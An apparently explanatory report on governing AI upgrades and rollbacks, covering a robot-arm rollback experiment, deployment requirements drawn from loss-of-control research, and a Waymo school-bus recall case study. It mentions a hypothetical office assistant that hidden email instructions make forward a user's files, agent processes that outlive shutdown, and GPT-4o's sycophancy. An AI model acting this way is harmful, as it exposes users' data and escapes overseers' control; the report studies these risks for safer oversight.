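The main comparison had 15 runs, each with six rounds of upgrades. An activation counts as unsafe if the candidate then causes unsafe behaviour. The table gives averages for the final round.

| Measure | Never upgrade | Install everything | Governed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 65.5% | 72.9% | 67.4% |
| Unsafe activations | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Tasks with a rule violation or near-violation | 10.2% | 28.2% | 9.4% |

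The governed system had no unsafe activations in any round. However, Qin and colleagues had designed most of the faults to fall under one of the four checks, and they acknowledge that real faults may be harder to catch. Even so, two of the eight types of faulty candidate passed the first screening. One of them raised the anomaly rate by 0.04, just under the limit of 0.05. Later stages caught both.

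On average, the governed system kept about a quarter of the benefit of upgrading, although Qin and colleagues also conclude that it kept most of it. Installing every upgrade raised task success by 7.4 points over never upgrading, while the governed system raised it by 1.9 points. The results varied a lot between runs, so the true share could be quite different. On these figures, though, a ban on all upgrades would have been just as safe as the governed system, and task success would have been only about 2 points lower.

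False alarms may explain the small gain. In another experiment, Qin and colleagues tested the governed system under three sets of rules, from relaxed to strict. They report "false-accept" rates of 54.4%, 58.9% and 64.4%, but the label must be wrong, because the system also intercepted every faulty candidate. In the text, they describe these figures as rejections, including some of good upgrades. The percentages correspond to 49, 53 and 58 out of 90, which would be the total from five runs with 18 good candidates each. If the figures were calculated that way, the system rejected more than half of the good upgrades even under the most relaxed rules.

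### The rollback test

To test rollback, Qin and colleagues activated upgrades and then disturbed the simulation. They made the sensors noisier, changed the distribution of objects, delayed the arm's movements, or did all three at once. They ran the test with five random seeds and made 48 rollback attempts per seed, 12 for each kind of disturbance.

Overall, 191 of 240 rollback attempts succeeded (79.6%), with a standard deviation of 6.2 percentage points between seeds. Because there were only five seeds, the long-run average could plausibly be anywhere from about 72% to 87%. Success rates for the four kinds of disturbance ranged from 78.3% to 81.7% (47 to 49 successes out of 60), so the test gives no reason to think any kind is harder than the others.

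A rollback counted as successful if it restored a safe, working state, even if the robot did its tasks less well than before. The success rate covers only rollbacks that the system started, so it leaves out cases where the monitor failed to detect a problem.

Qin and colleagues don't say what happened in the 49 failures. Elsewhere they say that rollbacks in general might fail because of corrupted data, mismatched software, a late trigger, or the loss of a safe way to stop. A physical robot would probably do worse, because the simulator restores an earlier state instantly, whereas a real arm might have to let go of an object and move to a safe position first.

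Task success recovered only partly after a rollback, and the paper gives neither a figure nor a reason. The most likely reason is that the disturbance was still there, since restoring the old module does not fix a noisy sensor. The old modules also completed only about two-thirds of their tasks in the main comparison.

Under mild disturbance, the system often restricted the new version before it failed completely, and it rolled the version back when the disturbance was stronger. Qin and colleagues do not report how often restriction alone was enough, the figure that would best show whether the milder response was worth having. Their rollback result shows that a graded rule should not end with rollback, because if one rollback in five fails, the developer also needs a way to shut the system down.

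### What a working rollback needs

To roll back, the developer must have kept a complete copy of the earlier version. For a robot skill, this means the module and its settings. For a chatbot, it means the weights and their original system prompt, filters and tool settings, because nobody has tested the old weights with the new prompt. Qin and colleagues estimate that the rollback success rate would have fallen to 58.3% without the recovery check, which includes confirming that the old version still loads. They calculated this from recorded runs and did not repeat the experiment, so the figure is only a rough guide.

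The old version must also work with the current data and tools. Suppose an upgraded agent converts its notes on 2,000 customers to a new format. The old version will load but cannot read the notes. *EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and Sah, 2026) studied agents that modify their own prompts and tools. Across 600 tasks, it found 197 changes that made the agent more capable but failed a test of whether the system could safely undo them in other circumstances. Better undo procedures helped a great deal, and recovery succeeded in 133 of 143 cases in one configuration that gave the model a richer language for describing how to reverse a change.

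A developer can lose the ability to roll back while a system is running, so checking it once before release is not enough. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied methods from industries such as aviation to a generic AI company that uses coding agents internally. They worked from public documents, so they derived their requirements by reasoning, not by observing a real company. One requirement is that nothing in the deployment may prevent a safe rollback or emergency shutdown "at any point during operation".

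If something prevents it, the company must detect this and restore both abilities before the AI may continue with any action that affects safety. In the customer notes example, the agent would have to stop such work until someone had restored a copy that the old version could read. If harm has already occurred, the company must stop the AI by other means, such as cutting its network connection or revoking its passwords, and then redesign the deployment before using it again. This rule is also graded, but the loss of a safeguard triggers it, so the company can act before the model has done anything wrong.

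The procedure needs rehearsal, and someone must have the authority to start it. OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed in September 2026 even though its monitors worked. Carlucci and colleagues found that public documents describe falling back to a weaker, trusted model but do not name anyone who can order this. The documents do name an executive-level role that can authorise a model's internal use before a full audit. Companies may well have privately given someone the authority to order a fallback, but outsiders cannot check.

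Finally, the surroundings must not have changed so much that the old version is unsafe in them. The disturbed simulation is one example. Monitoring can cause a similar problem. Carlucci and colleagues warn that replacing a model overnight leaves the new one with monitors that staff had adjusted to its predecessor. A rollback is also a sudden replacement, so a company that has spent three months adjusting its monitors to the new model should check that they still work on the old one. If the old version fails in current conditions and the new one is faulty, a rollback cannot make the system safe.

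Even a successful rollback does not undo what the new version has already done. Faulty code from a coding agent may already be running in other systems, and processes the agent started may continue after the company switches it off. Interrupting the agent can also cause damage, for instance if it has deleted an old database but not yet built the replacement. The company therefore needs a record of the agent's actions so that staff can find and reverse them separately from the rollback.

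### Old faults and reopened security holes

Qin and colleagues' recovery check covers whether the old version will load and whether the system can fall back on it, but not faults that people have found in the old version since its release. These faults can be serious, because the update is often meant to fix them.

Suppose an update to an office assistant fixes a security hole that let instructions hidden in an email make the assistant forward a user's files. The update also makes the assistant give dangerous advice about medicines. A rollback would stop the advice but reopen the hole, which may be more dangerous than before because attackers can learn about it from the announcement of the fix.

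If the security fix is a filter or a limit on what the email tool may do, the company can keep it and roll back only the model. It should then test the old model with the fix, because the two have never run together. If the fix is part of the new weights, the company cannot transfer it to the old ones. It could instead restore the old model with email access switched off, which combines a rollback with a restriction. Users would lose a useful function for some days, but I think that is clearly better than exposing their files.

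Companies can avoid much of this problem by releasing security fixes separately, a week or two before other changes. If they later roll back those changes, the version they return to already contains the fix. Separate releases are easy for fixes to filters and permissions, but expensive for fixes that require training.

### From a robot arm to a language model

In some ways, rollback should be easier for a chatbot than for a robot. A robot has one arm, which two versions cannot control at once, and it may be holding an object when the rollback starts. A company can run two versions of a chatbot side by side and move users from one to the other. But speed still matters. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o took about 24 hours, and the robot experiment measured only whether a rollback succeeded, not how long it took.

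Qin and colleagues argue that their four checks also apply to a new version of a single large model. The interface and recovery checks probably do. The behaviour check is much harder to transfer, because six averages may describe a grasping skill fairly well but cannot describe a chatbot that talks about thousands of subjects. Shadow deployment is also harder to use with chatbots. A difference in how two robot modules move the arm is a useful warning, but two chatbots will word nearly every answer differently, so someone must judge which differences matter. With an agent, the company also has to block or simulate the candidate's actions, and after the first few steps the test may reach a situation that no real user would produce.

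A robot skill is also a small part of a larger system. If a new grasping module fails, the robot can restore the old one and keep an improved placing module. A company that rolls back a language model loses all the improvements in the new weights, so it will be more reluctant to roll back.

For these reasons, the 79.6% success rate is a poor guide to chatbot rollbacks. The rate could be much higher for a simple chatbot that keeps no data between conversations, and lower for an agent that has been changing files and databases for weeks. A company can measure its own rate in the same way, by rehearsing rollbacks on a copy of the service with realistic data, deliberate faults and a fixed definition of success. If 60 varied rehearsals all succeed, it can be fairly confident that fewer than 5% of rollbacks would fail under those conditions.

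## Waymo and school buses: software fixes under a regulator

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, also had to choose between repairing, restricting and rolling back a faulty update, while its cars were carrying passengers on public roads. In autumn 2025, the cars were driving past school buses that had stopped for children. Waymo repaired the software and kept the cars in service. The school district in Austin, Texas, asked the company to stop driving during school travel hours, and a year later the federal regulator was still asking whether the repair was adequate.

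### An update with a side effect

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm, a folding sign on its side, is extended. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus, then drove around its front, close to children getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, learned of this from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so the agency thought similar incidents had very likely already happened, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

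Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing, published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars are designed not to block "priority vehicles", which include school buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. Using the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive off to make room. Together, the feature and the new prediction method caused the fault, much as several changes combined to make GPT-4o sycophantic.

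Most cars received the release in mid-September. Waymo's engineers noticed that the cars were passing school buses more often, and found the cause in October. On 30 October the company's Field Safety Committee decided to issue a fix outside the normal schedule. Waymo installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November, eight weeks after the first event the company links to the fault.

The filing does not discuss rolling back to the software used before 20 August. A rollback might have removed the new behaviour sooner, but the older software was not clearly safe. Education Week (2026) reports nine violations in Atlanta since May 2025, three months before the release that Waymo blames.

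### A recall that left the cars on the road

Waymo filed the recall on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles. A US manufacturer can carry out a recall by updating software, without bringing cars back to a garage. Waymo had finished the update 23 days earlier and owned every affected car, so the recall required no further repairs and no letters to owners. It was a narrow correction, comparable to a remote patch to a medical device.

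The recall still mattered legally because it put on record what Waymo believed the fault was and when the company had repaired it. NHTSA could later compare the dates of new incidents with the repair date.

### What Austin's cameras recorded

Every bus in the Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) has cameras that record illegal passes, so the city has an unusually good public count of them.

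| Date | Event | Waymo violations since the school year began |
|---|---|---|
| 29 October 2025 | The district first writes to Waymo | 12 |
| 5 November | Waymo tells the district that software updates are in place | 14 |
| 20 November | The district demands a pause during school travel hours | 19 |
| 19 December | A car passes a bus after the recall | At least 22 |
| January 2026 | The district asks again for a pause | 24 |

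The October count comes from NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. The November counts come from Austin ISD's letter, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025). The December count comes from The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows*, and the January count from Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. Education Week gives 23 for January.

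The district wrote that five of the 19 violations came after Waymo's 5 November assurance, and concluded that the updates were "clearly not working as intended". But the district's videos end on 14 November, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. All five violations therefore happened while Waymo was still installing the repair, so some of the cars may still have had the old software. They show that Waymo reassured the district too early, but they are poor evidence of whether the finished repair works.

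The later violations are better evidence. On 19 December, a Waymo car slowed without fully stopping as an adult and a child crossed in front of it near a school bus. On 12 January, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent a remote human assistant the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the federal accident investigators, describes this case and mentions another on 14 January, involving a bus on a special-needs route. Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* (2026) reports one more on 25 March.

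In the January case, a car waited correctly and then received a wrong answer from a person. The recall repair could not prevent that, because it fixed a different fault, in which cars put the bus's progress ahead of the duty to wait. That fault may not have explained every autumn case either. Waymo linked 12 citations to it, but Austin alone recorded 19 violations, so at least seven of the district's cases are not among those citations. Waymo had probably found a real cause, but it had too little evidence to treat it as the only one.

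### The district's proposal to stop during school travel hours

On 20 November, Austin ISD demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon. The pause would last until Waymo had made deeper software changes and could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. The district was asking for a restriction, because the cars could have kept driving at all other times. Waymo would still have lost more than eight hours of service a day, including both rush hours.

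The district's main reason was that a car had passed a stopped bus while a student was still in the road. The district's police chief, Wayne Sneed, argued that anyone who cares about children's safety should stop doing something they have documented to be unsafe. Another district official, Pickford, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, but "the Waymos were not learning". Fox 7 Austin reports that 98% of the drivers the district cites do not reoffend.

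The comparison with ticketed drivers is a little unfair to Waymo. One person may rarely encounter a stopped school bus, while Waymo's cars may encounter many every day, and the district counts the whole fleet as one offender. But the cars share their software, so a software fault affects all of them until Waymo fixes it.

Waymo disagreed that its cars threatened students and refused to pause, according to Pickford. It said the cars had driven on when nobody was in their path, and that its performance had improved materially since the update. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told The Robot Report that Waymo has twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, though he accepted that it should do better around school buses. On 12 January, five other vehicles illegally passed the same school bus as a Waymo car, four of them before it did.

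Waymo's general record is a good argument against taking its cars off the road, but a weak one against a restriction aimed at a particular fault. That record averages over millions of miles in which no child is about to step out from behind a bus. The lack of collisions is also limited evidence, because 24 passes without a collision would be consistent with a true collision rate of up to about 12% per pass. The real rate is probably much lower, since the cars' sensors still worked, but the company was asking the district to rely on that inference.

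The district had the stronger case while Waymo was still installing the repair, and again once violations continued after the recall. A narrower restriction might have been enough. For example, Waymo could have kept its cars off streets when school buses were scheduled to stop there, or put a human driver in every car that used those streets at those times.

Waymo did restrict its service for other faults in 2026. In May, it recalled 3,791 vehicles whose software might let them drive into standing water, and limited their use in bad weather while it worked on a remedy (NHTSA, 2026). In June, it stopped freeway driving until it had a repair for cars that could enter construction zones. *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (NHTSA, 2026) covers that recall. These limits may have been easier to accept because they did not interrupt the whole service during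 rush hour every school day.

### What would have shown that the repair worked

The district asked for a guarantee, which no test can provide. In its filing, Waymo mentions "successful validation" of the repair but gives no acceptance criterion or result. The two sides could have agreed on a standard that was short of a guarantee but more specific than Waymo's statement.

One option was to count school days without a violation. The district's letter gives an average of 1.5 violations a week. At that rate, two weeks without a violation would happen by chance only about 5% of the time, so they would have been fair evidence of some improvement. Showing that the rate had fallen by 90% would have taken about 20 weeks without a violation.

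The violations recorded after the repair do not settle whether it worked. The district recorded five more by late January, about six school weeks after Waymo finished the repair. At the old rate, it would have expected nine. The rate may well have fallen by nearly half, as Waymo's claim of improvement suggests, but even if it had not changed, there would be about a 12% chance of five or fewer violations.

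A weekly count also depends on how many cars are on the road and how often they meet a bus, so the number of stopped buses the cars encounter is a better basis. It is also better than distance, since a car can follow a bus for a kilometre without the bus stopping. On 3 December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) how often each car had encountered a stopped school bus, and which measures and criteria the company used to judge safety. NHTSA also asked whether Waymo had withdrawn the unmodified software and whether the changed component was interchangeable with earlier versions.

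If Waymo's cars met 500 stopped buses a week in Austin, 1.5 violations a week would be a failure rate of 0.3%. At that pace, it would take more than a year in Austin alone to collect the 30,000 encounters without a violation needed to claim a rate below 1 in 10,000. Combining data from several cities would be faster, provided that Waymo recorded violations equally well where buses have no cameras.

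Simulation can supply many more cases. Waymo could replay every recorded violation with the repaired software, then vary the road layout, the lights and the position of the children. This would test the known fault well, but it would not have exposed the error of 12 January unless it included the remote assistants. Tests with real buses also help, because the buses may differ from what the engineers imagined. Waymo and the district ran such tests in December with seven buses, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*, but Waymo's cars passed buses again afterwards.

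The proposed pause would have taken Waymo's cars off the road during school travel hours, so the company would have gathered no new evidence from those hours on whether the repair worked. It could have gathered that evidence by using cars with a human driver ready to brake and counting each time the driver had to intervene.

### NHTSA's second look

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a "recall query" into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. A recall query reviews whether a recall's remedy was adequate and can lead the agency to demand a new or wider recall. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the agency will also look for the causes of the incidents that followed the repair. NHTSA does not appear to have published a finding by early December.

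The agency found that most of the incidents it had identified took place after 17 November 2025. This is serious but does not prove that the repair had no effect, because the later period may be much longer. If violations occurred 1.5 times a week for 13 weeks before the repair and 0.6 times a week for 35 school weeks after it, slightly more than half would fall after the repair, even though the rate had dropped by 60%. Outsiders cannot do this calculation with the real figures because the total and the number reported by Waymo are confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post based on the agency's filing.

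Waymo says it has greatly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and has received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). If that account is complete, and Austin has kept recording and ticketing as before, Waymo has gone about 20 school weeks there without a citation. That would be good evidence that the current software and remote assistance work much better, but it would not show that the November 2025 repair was adequate, because Waymo may have made other changes after it.

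### Powers between a request and a suspension

Nobody ordered Waymo to stop driving during school travel hours. The district could issue $300 tickets and threaten to sue. Four days after the district demanded a pause, Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, emailed Waymo to ask whether it had paused or planned to, and asked about a software repair and a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

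California had responded much more harshly to Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. On 24 October, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to test and run cars without a driver. It said that the cars were not safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. Cruise could still test with a human driver on board. Two days later, it stopped its driverless service nationwide.

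Suspension was easier to justify for Cruise than it would have been for Waymo. A person had been badly hurt, and a regulator that doubts a company's account of an accident can hardly rely on that company to confirm a repair. But the department had tried a milder response two months earlier. After several incidents in August 2023, it asked Cruise to halve its fleet, and Cruise agreed.

In April 2025 the department proposed rules that would give such measures a firmer legal basis by letting it limit a company's fleet size, operating area, speed or permitted weather without suspending its permit. A regulator with these powers could respond to a fault confined to school buses by restricting driving near their routes, which is more proportionate than closing the whole service. However, California's rules do not apply in Texas.

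The department may already have imposed a limit of this kind. Albeu's *SHBA-ja heton Waymo-n pasi robotaksitë dyshohet se nuk ndalojnë pranë autobusëve shkollorë* (2026), an Albanian news report, says that the department barred Waymo from the state's freeways in November 2026 because cars had entered sections closed for roadworks. The claim rests on this one foreign report, which does not explain which legal power the department used. If it is right, the regulator imposed much the same restriction that Waymo had adopted voluntarily in June. The timing of the cars' entry into the closed sections would determine whether the ban was a sensible precaution or a response to a second failed repair. The department would also need to say what evidence it would accept before letting the cars back on the freeway, or it and Waymo could end up in the same dispute as in Austin.
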